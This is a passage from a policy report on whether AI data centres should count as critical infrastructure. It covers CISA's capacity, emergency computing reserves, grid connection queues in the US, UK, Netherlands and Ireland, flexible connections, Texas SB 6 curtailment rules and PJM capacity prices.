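CISA's shrinking capacity is therefore the most serious objection. Montgomery told the subcommittee that, by CISA's own assessment, 40% of posts in key areas were vacant. He said the administration's 2027 budget would cut another $707 million from the agency, including $58 million from its work with outside partners, a 65% reduction. Press reports put staff losses in the division that deals with industry as high as 95%. McKay, citing the Congressional Research Service, puts the budget cut at $386 million from 2025 funding, which would leave about $2.49 billion. Even with this smaller cut, CISA would be taking on a new sector with less money than it had in 2025.

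Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks a designation could help, but only if it settles who is in charge and how they will respond. He told ClearanceJobs that if CISA loses capacity as data centres become more important, policymakers "trade substance for ceremony". Doc McConnell, head of policy at the security company Finite State, says the real value comes from pooling resources and dealing with risks together. His chief executive, Matt Wyckhouse, supports the status but calls it "only the starting point". John Carberry of the cybersecurity company Xcape is keener and considers the change long overdue.

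Supporters can reply that they want the money too, and the American Security Project asks for both the designation and the money in the same recommendation. But the president can create a sector with a signature, while extra money needs a vote in Congress, so the designation could easily come without the money.

It might then leave other operators worse off. In late August CISA stopped offering six kinds of free security assessment to critical infrastructure operators. James Lewis, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis, told McKay that some local water utilities have about 12 employees, one of whom handles cybersecurity in his spare time. Amazon and Microsoft can pay for their own assessments. If CISA's staff spend more time on the big cloud companies, the water utilities will probably get less help, though they need it more.

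Hayden also expects agencies to fight over who should lead. The Commerce and Treasury departments have taken larger roles in AI policy under Trump, and Hayden recalls that efforts to create a space sector stalled partly because everyone in government had to agree on one lead agency. Bob Kolasky, the former CISA official, warns that the 16 existing sectors work very unevenly, so copying their structure would not guarantee success. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the August proposal, argues that CISA is the natural choice because it has experience with other sectors and with problems that cross between them. She may be right, but the agencies that would have to give way haven't agreed to this.

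Another worry is that companies would use critical status to overcome local opposition to new data centres. Supporters have given some grounds for this. Americans for Responsible Innovation says the lead agency could help speed up construction, for example by streamlining permits, and the American Security Project wants faster permits for the energy projects that data centres need. The legal effect would be limited, since federal law cannot substitute for local zoning approval and a county could still refuse. But residents who object to a site's noise or water use would be accused of obstructing national security, and some county boards would find that pressure hard to resist.

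New security rules could also favour large companies, which can spread the cost of guards, background checks and audits over more revenue. The American Security Project believes that today's overlapping rules already favour them, and that a single federal framework would make building easier. Its 100-megawatt cutoff would exempt small operators. Creating a critical infrastructure sector doesn't have to mean new rules. Montgomery, for example, opposes giving the lead agency for his proposed space sector any regulatory role, because he expects another layer of regulation to add inefficiency rather than security.

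### Which facilities would pass the test?

CISA's four-part test from 2021 is meant for whole sectors, but applying it to three kinds of facility gives very different answers.

| Condition | Cloud region serving hospitals | Cluster used only to train models | Public supercomputer for weather forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performs a common function for society | Yes | Doubtful, if it serves one developer | Yes |
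| A week's loss would be debilitating | Probably, if the hospitals have no backup | Probably not | Possibly, depending on the weather and the backup |
| Existing rules leave a gap | Yes, for private customers | Yes, especially on theft of models | Small, since the government owns it |
| Coordination would bring a real gain | Yes | Some, mainly warnings about spies | Little |

A cloud region is a group of data centres in one area that a provider runs as a unit. If hospitals lost access to one for a week, they would have to work on paper, postpone operations and treat patients without their full records. Three British hospitals had similar problems in the 2022 heatwave. A hospital that keeps a working copy of its systems in another region might restore them within hours.

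However, everyone who lost service would need space elsewhere at the same time, and the American Security Project puts spare data centre capacity at only about 1%. Cloud providers that run the most sensitive federal systems must keep backup capacity under FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services. Private hospitals have no such backup unless they arrange it themselves. This gap in protection is the clearest case for critical status, though it has little to do with AI.

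Losing a training cluster for a week would mostly harm its owner. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they could resume from the last copy. The company would lose a week of progress and pay for idle chips, and its customers might get the next model a week late. The delay could matter more if the armed forces urgently needed that model, but this would be rare.

Model theft is a worse danger at a training cluster than an outage, but the legal definition of critical infrastructure covers it poorly. The definition is based on the effects of a system being incapacitated or destroyed, and a thief can copy a model while the cluster keeps running. Security standards aimed at theft would address this danger more directly than critical status would.

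A training cluster can also harm people who don't use what it produces. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that if large data centres suddenly disconnect during a grid disturbance, the loss of demand can destabilise a whole region's electricity supply. The American Security Project adds that attackers could manipulate a single site's workload to make its demand jump or fall by more than 100 megawatts. These are good reasons for strict rules on how such sites connect to the grid and operate on it. The same reasons apply equally to an aluminium smelter of the same size, which suggests that the rules belong in electricity regulation.

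How critical a weather supercomputer is depends largely on the weather. In calm weather, forecasters could use other countries' forecasts and lose some local detail, but with a hurricane approaching, less accurate forecasts could delay an evacuation and lead to deaths. The government could remove most of this danger by buying a second machine and putting it in another place. The supercomputer is therefore important, but funding a backup matters more than assigning it to a critical infrastructure sector, and there is already a sector for government facilities.

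The American Security Project's size limit would classify these three cases almost backwards. A big training cluster would qualify, but a weather supercomputer would not, since even LineShine falls well below the limit. Nor would a cloud region that holds hospital records in several medium-sized buildings and does little AI work.

A better rule would classify data centres by the services they run and who depends on them. Americans for Responsible Innovation moves in this direction by suggesting that CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology classify AI systems by use, sector and potential harm. Such a rule would be harder to administer than a megawatt threshold, because officials would need to know what customers run in each building, and that can change within months if, for example, a cluster switches from training a model to serving hospitals.

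### A computing reserve for emergencies

Critical infrastructure status protects a facility so that it can keep serving its existing customers. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) instead described how the government could use computers across the country to serve the public in an emergency. The council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, compared this to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which lets the armed forces use civilian aircraft in a crisis.

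The model was the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which government agencies, companies and universities formed in March 2020. Within a week they had a system for sharing their computers, largely because they could borrow the National Science Foundation's process for reviewing proposals. By October 2021 the consortium had 43 members, whose computers had a combined speed of over 600 petaflops, or 6 × 10^17 operations per second. It had reviewed more than 180 proposals and supported over 100 projects, on subjects such as the structure of the virus, possible treatments and the delivery of medical supplies.

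The council also recorded that the consortium took machines and staff away from other research, which fell behind. The consortium had no formal agreements about who would own the results, so it could support only work that researchers were free to publish. That ruled out much of what drug companies and hospitals might have wanted to do.

The reserve would have dealt with these problems in advance. A programme office costing about $2 million a year would sign agreements with computer owners, set the conditions for activating the reserve and hold at least one exercise a year. A shared software platform would cost another $2 million a year. Agencies would spend an extra 20% on their computing resources. Their own researchers would normally use the added capacity, but in an emergency the owners would hand over a much larger share of their machines.

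Hewlett Packard Enterprise advised the council not to let volunteers opt out when their machines were needed in an emergency, because they might change their minds. The company also pointed out that the emergency might put some of those machines out of action. A reserve would therefore still need the protection that critical infrastructure status is supposed to provide.

The council planned to set up a working group, hold events and build links with other national reserves. There is no public sign that the government ever opened the programme office or bought the extra capacity. The government still encourages sharing, but in a weaker form. The White House's science office has told agencies to explore "innovative models for resource aggregation and sharing" and partnerships with companies, according to MeriTalk's *AI, Quantum, and Security Top OSTP's Research Priorities*.

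A new reserve would have to differ considerably from the 2021 plan. LineShine alone is more than three times as fast as the whole consortium was, and a few cloud companies now own most AI computing capacity. Adding 20% to federal supercomputers would give the government little of that capacity, so it would need contracts that let it buy time from those companies at short notice. The blueprint suggested paying commercial cloud providers for the use of their machines, but only as one option to explore.

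### The American debate in autumn 2026

In August 2026 the White House removed data centres from its list of critical and emerging technologies, which looked like a step away from classing them as critical infrastructure. The previous version, the National Science and Technology Council's *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2024), named advanced cloud services and "high-performance data storage and data centers" under advanced computing. The new list, an appendix to the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), omits both but still includes "high-performance supercomputing, including for AI applications". The number of categories fell from 18 to 14.

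The removal has no effect on critical infrastructure status. The list sets priorities for agencies' research and development, and a facility can be vital to the country without needing any research. Gas turbine engines and batteries were also removed, which does not mean that power stations stopped being critical.

Mugglehead's *White House cuts data centers, batteries from critical technology list* (2026), an article in an investment magazine, suggests that officials now see building data centres as a job for private companies. This is plausible because, under the strategy, agencies are to spend federal money where it complements private investment. The White House also repeats an earlier plan for a centre led by the Department of Homeland Security, which would provide one of the main benefits of a new sector, without creating one, by sharing information about threats to AI across the existing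 sectors.

In the autumn, US officials talked more about how infrastructure operators use AI than about protecting AI as infrastructure. *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reports that in September the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, urged chief executives to monitor the AI agents operating in their critical systems. *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) notes that the agency's plan, published in October, mentions AI only briefly.

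As of early December there are still 16 critical infrastructure sectors. Kolasky expects data centre operators and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to gain critical status eventually. ANCHOR-CI now allows this without a new sector. But CISA still has only an acting director. Trump's nominee, Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the software company Palantir, was due before a Senate committee on 19 November. The government is running on temporary funding that expires on 11 December, so CISA doesn't yet know how much money it will have to protect the sectors it already leads.

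## Should computing facilities get earlier connections to the grid?

Critical infrastructure status does not entitle a data centre to electricity, so a new site has to wait for a grid connection like any other large customer. Some governments now help certain data centres connect sooner. The case for this is fairly strong when a site cuts its use at peak times or brings its own power plant, because it then needs less capacity from the grid. The case is much weaker when it rests only on the importance of AI, because moving one project up the queue adds no capacity and makes someone else wait longer.

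### How a large site gets connected

Electricity companies call a very big customer a large load. Connecting one usually takes four steps:

1. **Application.** The developer tells the local utility or grid operator where the site is, how many megawatts it wants and how quickly its demand will grow.
2. **Study.** Engineers model the network with the new load added, usually at the most demanding times of year. They check whether any equipment would overload, including when a major line or power plant has already failed.
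3. **Network upgrades.** If the model shows a problem, the operator lists the lines, transformers or substations it would have to build. The developer signs an agreement that settles its share of the cost.
4. **Energisation.** The operator switches on the supply, often in stages as the developer fills the building with computers.

Queues form mainly because the third step is so slow. A new power plant can take more than four years to bring online, and transmission lines take even longer, according to a passage quoted to federal regulators by SEIA (2025), the American solar industry's trade association. Permits can take up to 17 years for a transmission line, compared with less than three for a gas pipeline, according to Evergreen Action's *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026). The climate group says the United States needs about 5,000 miles of new high-voltage line a year and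 built about 300 in 2024. Demand is also growing. In *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), BloombergNEF expects data centres' electricity use to quadruple by 2035, when they would use 7% of the world's power.

Speculative applications make the wait longer. Suppose a substation has 300 megawatts to spare. Developer A asks for 250, and a month later developer B asks for 200. The engineers have to assume that A will build, which leaves 50 megawatts, so they tell B to wait four years for a new line. If A never builds, B has waited for a line that nobody needed. If A withdraws halfway through, the engineers must redo B's study and probably those of the developers behind B.

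Developers have good reason to apply for more power than they need, because an application costs little compared with the value of an early place in the queue. A company planning one data centre may apply to several utilities and build wherever it gets the first good offer. AEP Ohio had about 30 gigawatts of data centre requests before state regulators, in 2025, made new data centres commit to paying for at least 85% of the power they asked for. Requests then fell to about 13 gigawatts. This suggests that many requests were never firm, although some of the developers who left may have had real projects that the new terms made too expensive.

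### By date, by readiness or by public value

The traditional rule is first come, first served. It is simple and gives officials little room for favouritism, but it rewards whoever files first, including developers with no land or money.

A grid operator can instead prioritise the projects that are most ready to build, by asking for proof of land rights, planning permission or finance. BloombergNEF considers such minimum requirements simple to impose and fairly easy to meet. They remove weak projects but don't help an operator choose between serious ones. Large deposits also favour rich companies, since a technology company can raise the money much more easily than a housing association.

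Unlike the other methods, ranking by public value directly addresses which uses of electricity matter most. But somebody has to decide the order, and every industry will lobby for a high place in it. The Power for the People Act, a bill before the US Congress, would create a separate queue for data centres. The *Power for the People Fact Sheet* from Rep. Tonko's office says the bill would favour data centres that bring new generation and batteries, reduce pollution and create well-paid jobs. That would rank data centres against each other without deciding whether any of them should come before a factory.

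Operators can also study applications in groups, so that one withdrawal disrupts fewer studies. Texas is trying this with a process called Batch Zero, but BloombergNEF has found no evidence yet that it helps.

### United States

American states have traditionally regulated how large customers connect to the grid. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, to consider taking on part of that job. He used an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which FERC describes as a "pre-proposal" for asking questions before the agency drafts a rule.

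The notice covered loads above 20 megawatts. According to *FERC Order Unlocks New Rules for AI-Driven Demand*, an article by Enchanted Rock, which sells on-site power systems, the notice offered a fast study, within 60 days, to sites that agreed to cut their power use on request or run their own generators nearby.

The utilities objected through their trade association, the Edison Electric Institute, which wanted a minimum of 100 megawatts and argued that states already regulate connections for retail customers, according to ENR's *Energy Sector Debates New US Rules*. Bradley's *Faster Interconnections for Large Loads Are Coming* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the opposing argument that FERC would regulate only the connection to the transmission system, while states would keep control over retail sales and over where companies build power plants. A Senate bill would settle the dispute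 by giving FERC explicit authority over loads of 150 megawatts or more, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *GRID Savings Act Section-by-Section*.

In April 2026 FERC promised "quick, efficient, and legally durable" action by the end of June (quoted in Troutman Energy Report). On 18 June it issued separate orders to six regional grid operators instead of writing a national rule. The orders require each operator to defend its present terms for large loads or propose better ones. Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) says the orders set no single national tariff but give explicit guidance on what FERC expects. Hissom, a utility accountant, thinks this method is faster and harder to challenge in court, and reports that the backlog is expected to shrink.

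However, the orders leave out three of the five largest AI sites. Colossus 2, Abilene and Fairwater Atlanta are in parts of Tennessee, Texas and Georgia that none of the six operators covers. The other two, New Carlisle and Prometheus, are within the six regions.

FERC had already gone further with PJM, the country's largest grid operator, whose territory includes New Carlisle and Prometheus. Data centre developers there wanted to build beside power plants to avoid a long wait for a connection to the public network. FERC (2026) calls this co-located load, meaning a customer connected to a power plant's equipment on the plant's side of its grid connection. In February 2025 the commission questioned whether PJM's rules for these arrangements were fair, and on 18 December it ordered new ones, according to Blank Rome's *FERC Issues Order Clarifying Data Center and Large Load Interconnection Procedures*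 (2025).

The order lets a co-located data centre reserve less from the grid than it uses in total. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains two of the new services. Under "firm contract demand", the customer reserves a fixed amount, PJM plans only for that amount, and the customer pays a penalty if it takes more. Under "non-firm contract demand", the customer uses whatever capacity is available and PJM cuts it off before firm customers. A third service covers customers waiting for network upgrades.

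For example, a 500-megawatt data centre with a 400-megawatt plant next door could reserve 100 megawatts from the grid. PJM would then need far fewer upgrades, and the site could open earlier. But if the plant broke down, the data centre would have to shed 400 megawatts almost at once or break its contract.

Other customers also face a risk, because a plant that already supplies the public could sell its output to a data centre instead. According to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*, FERC does not let an existing plant withdraw capacity from the grid until all the upgrades needed for reliability are in service, and the plant must pay for them. This protection is important, but it also means that building beside an existing plant may save less time than developers hoped.

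In the central states, FERC has approved the grid operator SPP's proposal to handle "high impact" large loads through a separate process, according to FERC's *Order Regarding Intent to Act* (2026). Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* also lists an approval for a non-firm service there.

Congress also passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The Senate approved it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*), and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December (Blum, 2026, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*). It became law on 3 December (White House, 2026, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*).

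The Act mostly helps data centres indirectly. It speeds up permits for power lines, pipelines and power plants, narrows environmental reviews and makes it harder for a president to withdraw a permit. Blum calls it "very much a data center bill" because power is the biggest obstacle to new AI sites, although most of its text is about other things. But *Data centers aren't getting the federal fast lane they hoped for* (Allsup, 2026) finds that developers face a more fractured set of rules than ever. *Data Center Power Under BAAJA* (Dajani, 2026) points out that an early place in a utility's queue doesn't guarantee power, and what a project contributes to the power system may matter more.

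People disagree about whether the Act favours data centres. *BAAJA, data centers, and (un)affordability* (Kircher and Cha, 2026) argues that the Act will make connecting them cheaper and faster while giving communities less say. Evergreen Action replies that more transmission will benefit everyone waiting to connect, and will let data centres use clean power from the grid instead of burning gas on site. According to Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026), both sides exaggerate.

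The Act also makes large data centres pay for grid upgrades, although a follow-up bill would exempt some of them. The Senate has passed that bill, and the House will probably vote on it on 8 December, according to *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* (Johnson, 2026).

### United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Ireland

Britain now orders its grid connection queue by readiness instead of date, and is adding some ranking by public value. In April 2025 the energy regulator, Ofgem, approved a reform that put ready projects first. Power plants also had to fit the government's plan for the energy system, but large customers only had to show that they were ready.

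That turned out to be a weak filter. Ofgem found that requests from large customers rose from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 gigawatts in June 2025. About 140 data centre projects accounted for roughly 50 gigawatts, more than Britain's peak demand. In early 2026 Ofgem asked for views on stricter tests and on how to favour strategically important projects.

The government had already chosen to favour data centre projects in its AI Growth Zones. Under this scheme, announced in January 2025, ministers help developers in designated areas get planning permission and power. Applicants for zone status generally had to show that their site could have at least 500 megawatts by 2030. In November 2025 ministers said they would steer grid capacity freed from the connection queue towards the zones and let developers there build their own high-voltage lines and substations.

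Zones can save time if ministers put them where the network has spare capacity, such as near a closed power station. BloombergNEF sees this as the main advantage of special zones generally. A zone where the network is congested would mostly shift the shortage to other users.

The Netherlands gives data centres no such preference. Its network is so congested that thousands of businesses are waiting for a connection or a bigger one. In 2024 the regulator, ACM, let network companies in congested areas depart from first come, first served and prioritise three groups of projects. Projects that relieve congestion came first, such as batteries run in a way that frees capacity. Security services came next, including defence, the police and emergency health care, followed by basic needs such as housing, schools and drinking water.

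None of these groups included data centres as a category, so an ordinary data centre had to wait behind a school that applied later. One that freed more capacity than it used could in principle have qualified under the first group. Factories that wanted to replace gas boilers with electric ones got no priority either. The Dutch ranking therefore protects homes and public services well, but does little for industry or the move away from fossil fuels.

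Ireland requires new data centres to provide generation or storage as a condition of connecting to the grid. Data centres used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, and for several years the grid operator had effectively stopped accepting new ones around Dublin. The regulator, the CRU, set out the conditions for new connections in December 2025. The generation or storage must be on site or nearby, be able to match the demand the data centre requests, and supply the wholesale market. After a grace period, the data centre must also meet 80% of its annual demand from new Irish renewable projects. Network companies also consider whether the grid in the chosen area is already constrained.

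The Irish conditions are much stricter than anything FERC has ordered, and should protect other customers from a shortage of power plants. But the generators will often burn gas, and small developers may not be able to afford them. The conditions also do not add transmission lines, so a facility's location still matters.

### Flexible connections

Grids have spare capacity for most of the year because operators build them to meet demand on a few very cold evenings or hot afternoons. With a flexible (or "non-firm") connection, a customer agrees to use less power at those times and connects sooner in return. The operator can then delay or avoid some upgrades.

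In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much room this could create. They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas that together cover about 95% of the country's peak demand. For each area, they treated the highest summer and winter peaks on record as the most the system could serve. Then they added a constant new load and cut it back whenever total demand would have exceeded that limit. They increased the new load until the cuts reached a chosen share of the energy it would have used in a year without them.

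A year has 8,760 hours, and 0.25% of that is 21.9. A cut of 0.25% in a site's annual energy is therefore equal to shutting it down completely for about 22 hours. In practice the cuts would be shallower and last for more hours in total, as the study's results show:

| Energy cut in a year | Equivalent full shutdown | Average hours with some cut | New load the grid could take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 22 hours | 85 | 76 GW |
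| 0.5% | 44 hours | 177 | 98 GW |
| 1% | 88 hours | 366 | 126 GW |

Even the lowest row's capacity is nearly four times the combined capacity of the 99 large AI sites that Epoch AI tracks. The average cut in an affected hour is about a quarter of the site's load (22 divided by 85). Each cut would last 1.7 hours on average, and the new load could keep at least half its power in 88% of the affected hours.

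This arrangement looks very favorable for a developer. A site that waits a year for a firm connection loses 8,760 hours of work, about 400 times the equivalent of 22 hours it would lose each year by connecting now and accepting the cuts.

The grid may not be able to take 76 gigawatts so easily. The study didn't model bottlenecks in the transmission network, so a site behind an overloaded line might still have to wait for a new one. It also assumed that a system which once met a record peak can supply that much at any time in the same season, but power plants close for maintenance in mild months and sometimes break down. The cuts are averages over nine years, and a single bad winter could require much longer ones. The study presents its results as a first estimate of the grid's spare capacity rather than a plan for using it.

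The grid's spare capacity is also limited. Increasing the load by about two-thirds, from 76 to 126 gigawatts, quadruples the share of energy that each site loses. Developers who connect early would either get the best terms or see their terms worsen as others connected.

#### Can AI data centres actually cut their use?

In May 2025 the software company Emerald AI, working with Oracle, Nvidia and the local utility, ran a trial on 256 processors at a data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. Emerald AI's software slowed or paused jobs that could wait and protected urgent ones. The cluster cut its power use by 25% for three hours while demand was high, and the jobs still met the service standards the team had set.

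The cut in the trial matched the average cut in the Duke study and lasted longer than the average event. But in about one in eight affected hours in the study, cuts of more than half would be needed, which the trial didn't test. The trial was also tiny compared with a site such as Colossus 2.

Google has gone beyond trials. In 2024 it reduced its machine-learning work during three grid events in Nebraska, and in 2025 it signed agreements to do the same for utilities in Indiana and Tennessee. A company that runs its own models on its own chips can arrange this fairly easily. It is harder where one company owns the building and another uses it. At New Carlisle, for example, Amazon would have to agree with Anthropic about which work to slow down.

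The type of work also matters. A developer can pause a training run without losing much. Inference for customers is harder to pause, and air conditioning strains the grid on hot afternoons, during working hours. Some requests can move to another region, but only if that region has idle chips and isn't in the same heatwave. Many sites would run diesel generators instead, which would pollute the neighbourhood on days when the air may already be bad.

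Grid operators also need to be sure the cuts will happen. If an operator thinks a data centre might ignore a request, it will build the upgrades anyway and the site will connect no sooner. A policy brief from Duke's Nicholas Institute says FERC would need rules that let flexible sites avoid or defer transmission upgrades, reduce the amount of generating capacity bought for them and give them non-firm rights to take power. It also recommends clear study deadlines and queue priority. Automatic controls and heavy penalties would probably convince operators more than promises would.

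### Is faster connection in the national interest?

Supporters of priority argue that AI matters for defence, science and economic growth, and that developers will build elsewhere if a country makes them wait for a connection. Governments also have more control over computing at home than abroad. These arguments are serious because AI is improving quickly and much of its development depends on a few very large sites.

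A country benefits from having enough computing power, but a grid queue deals with individual sites. The same 500-megawatt connection could serve medical research, military planning or targeted advertising. An application to a utility states how many megawatts a site needs but includes little about what its computers will do. Unless someone checks how each site is used, a general priority for AI would go to whichever companies are building data centres.

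Developers of computing facilities have other ways to get power quickly. BloombergNEF describes "huge financial rewards" for opening a site early, so developers could pay for batteries, accept cuts to their power supply or bid for scarce grid capacity. A government that moves them up the connection queue for free is giving away something they would have paid for.

The best argument for earlier connections is that developers who can't get one will burn gas on site. Evergreen Action says they have proposed about 90 gigawatts of off-grid gas plants. BloombergNEF estimates that building and running all the gas plants announced for American data centres would add emissions equal to 10% of those from the country's whole power sector in 2025. Many of the plants are meant to be temporary, but owners may keep running them after the grid connection arrives. Kircher and Cha worry that higher charges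 for grid connections will push even more developers towards gas. The risk of more on-site gas is a good reason to offer quick flexible connections, but it doesn't justify giving data centres firm capacity ahead of everyone else.

Data centres that take up spare grid capacity can delay connections for other users. In 2022 the Greater London Authority warned that some large housing projects in three west London boroughs might have to wait until 2035 for new electricity connections, partly because data centres had taken up the spare capacity. If each home adds 2 kilowatts to the evening peak, a 100-megawatt data centre uses as much capacity as 50,000 homes. It would equal fewer homes if they had electric heating and car chargers, but one data centre can still delay building across a whole district.

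Factories and transport companies also need grid connections. A steelworks that wants an electric furnace, or a bus company that wants to charge its fleet overnight, often can't move to wherever the grid has room, but a cluster that only trains models usually can. Data centres also create few permanent jobs, as Kircher and Cha point out, so a region that gives its last 200 megawatts of grid capacity to one may lose a factory that would have employed far more people.

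Priority could also make data centres less popular. In Heatmap's polling, 71% of Americans said they would oppose one near their home, up from 42% a year earlier. People who already object to the noise and water use would have a stronger complaint if the site also delayed new housing.

A fairer policy would let data centres connect early if they use capacity that nobody else needs at the time or add capacity of their own. The grid operator would cut their power first when demand peaks, and would enforce those cuts. Firm capacity would go to ready projects in queue order, with some set aside for homes and public services, whose developers can't afford to build their own power plants. FERC could probably defend most of this policy. Federal law forbids it to allow undue preference, but a customer that accepts cuts is asking for a different service. A rule that gave AI priority simply because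 it is AI would be much harder to defend.

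## Who loses power first in a shortage, and who pays for new supply?

Grid operators usually try to spare hospitals and waterworks when they have to cut customers off. Data centres are rarely on the protected list, but large ones often keep their power because of how they connect to the grid. Texas has decided that some data centres should give up grid power before households do. Americans are also arguing about who pays for the power plants and lines that data centres need. Data centres have clearly raised costs in grid operator PJM's region, though in other places extra demand has lowered rates.

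### How operators ration electricity

Supply and demand on a grid have to match from second to second. When reserves run low, operators first ask or pay customers to use less, and they disconnect unwilling customers only as a last resort. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, follows roughly these steps, the first two of which come from Butler (2026), in *ERCOT Operations*:

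1. **Voluntary cuts.** When fast-acting reserves fall below 3,100 megawatts and won't recover within half an hour, ERCOT asks customers who signed up in advance to reduce their use. (It was still building the system for this in June.)
2. **Paid cuts.** Below 3,000 megawatts, ERCOT can call on customers and generators that it pays to respond within 10 or 30 minutes.
3. **Emergency alerts.** As reserves fall further, ERCOT uses up its remaining options, including appeals to the public and, under a new law, orders to some large sites to switch to their backup generators.
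4. **Rotating outages.** ERCOT tells each local network company how many megawatts to drop. The company switches off some neighbourhoods for a while, then restores them and switches off others.

In the last step, power companies switch off whole circuits, so a house that shares a circuit with an exempt hospital also keeps its power. Each exempt circuit leaves fewer circuits to share the outages. In the Texas winter storm of February 2021, the shortage was so large that companies ran out of circuits to rotate, and many homes had no power for days. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

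A large data centre normally connects directly to the high-voltage transmission network. Rotating outages switch off neighbourhood circuits, so the data centre can stay on even if no one decided to protect it. In 2021, Texans in freezing homes could see nearby industrial sites still running, and Utility Dive describes the state's new law as partly a response to that.

The United States has no national list of who keeps power in a shortage. Utilities draw up their own plans under state and federal rules, and typically spare hospitals, emergency services and water systems. Texas regulators set up a fund for backup power at critical facilities, and gave hospitals, nursing homes, emergency response centres and water utilities as examples (Public Utility Commission of Texas, *PUC of Texas Adopts Rule for Texas Backup Power Package Program*, 2026). The federal government has treated data centres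 more as a source of backup power than as facilities to protect. During a winter storm in January 2026, the Energy Department authorised ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, to call on backup generators at data centres and other large sites.

Britain's emergency code would cut power to areas in turn, for three hours at a time, while protecting certain sites, including major hospitals. Sites that run communications services of national importance can apply for protection, but the 2024 designation of data centres as critical infrastructure did not put them on the protected list. Ireland's network companies can tell large users, including data centres, to cut their demand before households lose power. Critical infrastructure status therefore doesn't seem to have given data centres higher priority for power anywhere, and governments that have changed data centres' priority have mostly lowered it.

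### Texas Senate Bill 6

Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) in June 2025. It contains four separate provisions, which cover different sites and are at different stages, although people often describe it as a law that makes data centres cut power use first.

| Provision | Sites covered | What can happen in a shortage | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
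| Backup or cut | New or expanded sites above 75 MW, with backup generators for at least half their demand | ERCOT can have the site run its generators or cut its use | Operating rules in draft |
| Shared outages | Sites connected at transmission voltage after 2025, with no minimum size | The utility can switch the site off while it is cutting off other customers | ERCOT had not started its part in August |
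| Co-location | New sites above 75 MW beside an existing power plant | Regulators can make emergency cuts a condition of approval | Applied to two AI data centres |
| Paid cuts | Sites of at least 75 MW that volunteer | Owners compete to sell cuts, with at least 24 hours' notice | In development |

Only the backup and co-location provisions can make a data centre lose power before households do. ERCOT may issue a backup order once it has used almost everything it can buy on the market, before rotating outages begin. The shared-outage provision simply removes the accidental protection that large sites used to have. A separate state rule, *Load Shedding, Curtailments, and Redispatch*, requires emergency load shedding to be "non-discriminatory".

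The shared-outage provision has exemptions for critical natural gas facilities and for industrial customers whose own premises would become dangerous in a power cut. A data centre that holds hospital records would have difficulty qualifying, because the danger would be at the hospital. Federal critical infrastructure status isn't grounds for exemption.

Only the co-location provision has had a real test. Crusoe, a data centre developer, planned a 260-megawatt AI site with Google next to an existing 265.5-megawatt wind farm. According to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026), the state's utility commission approved the plan on 24 July 2026 on condition that the site stop taking grid power within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction, and receive no payment for doing so. ERCOT must give an hour's notice "when practicable". ERCOT estimates that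 a megawatt serves about 250 homes at peak, so the cut would free enough power for about 65,000 homes.

The developers called this double-counting. The commission had already ordered a neighbouring 265-megawatt Crusoe site to cut its entire load, so two data centres would have to give up 525.5 megawatts because of one wind farm half that size. The commission replied that if only one site shut down, the other would use the wind power before it reached the grid. It was right about the engineering, since the public gets the wind farm's whole output only when both sites are off. ERCOT also feared that companies would pair huge data centres with very small generators to protect most of their demand from cuts.

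Crusoe also warned that sudden shutdowns could damage servers and lose data. The commission treated this as a risk that developers accept in return for a faster connection. That is reasonable for a new site, whose owner can install batteries or build somewhere else. It would be harder to justify for an existing site whose owner never accepted that risk, but SB 6 mostly does not apply to existing sites.

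The rest of the law is taking longer. As of August, ERCOT hadn't settled when it could issue backup orders (ERCOT, 2026, *89th Legislative Session*). It planned to present draft rules on 6 October (ERCOT, 2026, *Workshop to share proposed operational framework for implementing SB6-related Large Load curtailments*). In July the state's energy agencies asked lawmakers for more authority over data centres (Weber, 2026, *Texas energy agencies want more authority over data centers*), and in August Abbott paused new connections for an audit. In September, however, the commission loosened its proposed connection rules by dropping a non-refundable fee and giving developers more time to start using their power (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*).

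### How one customer's demand raises other people's bills

A data centre can pay its own electricity bill in full and still make everyone else's larger. This can happen in three ways.

**Capacity prices.** PJM, a grid operator serving about 67 million people, holds auctions in which power plant owners promise to have their plants available in a future year. PJM pays every winner the same price per megawatt. If it expects more demand, it has to accept more expensive offers, and it pays the higher price to all the winners, including owners of plants built decades ago.

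PJM's capacity price was $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year starting June 2024, $269.92 for the following year, and at least $325 in each of the three auctions since, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). For a home that needs 2 kilowatts at the peak, the rise from $28.92 to $325 would raise the yearly capacity cost from about $21 to $237, if the supplier bought all its capacity at auction and passed on the full price.

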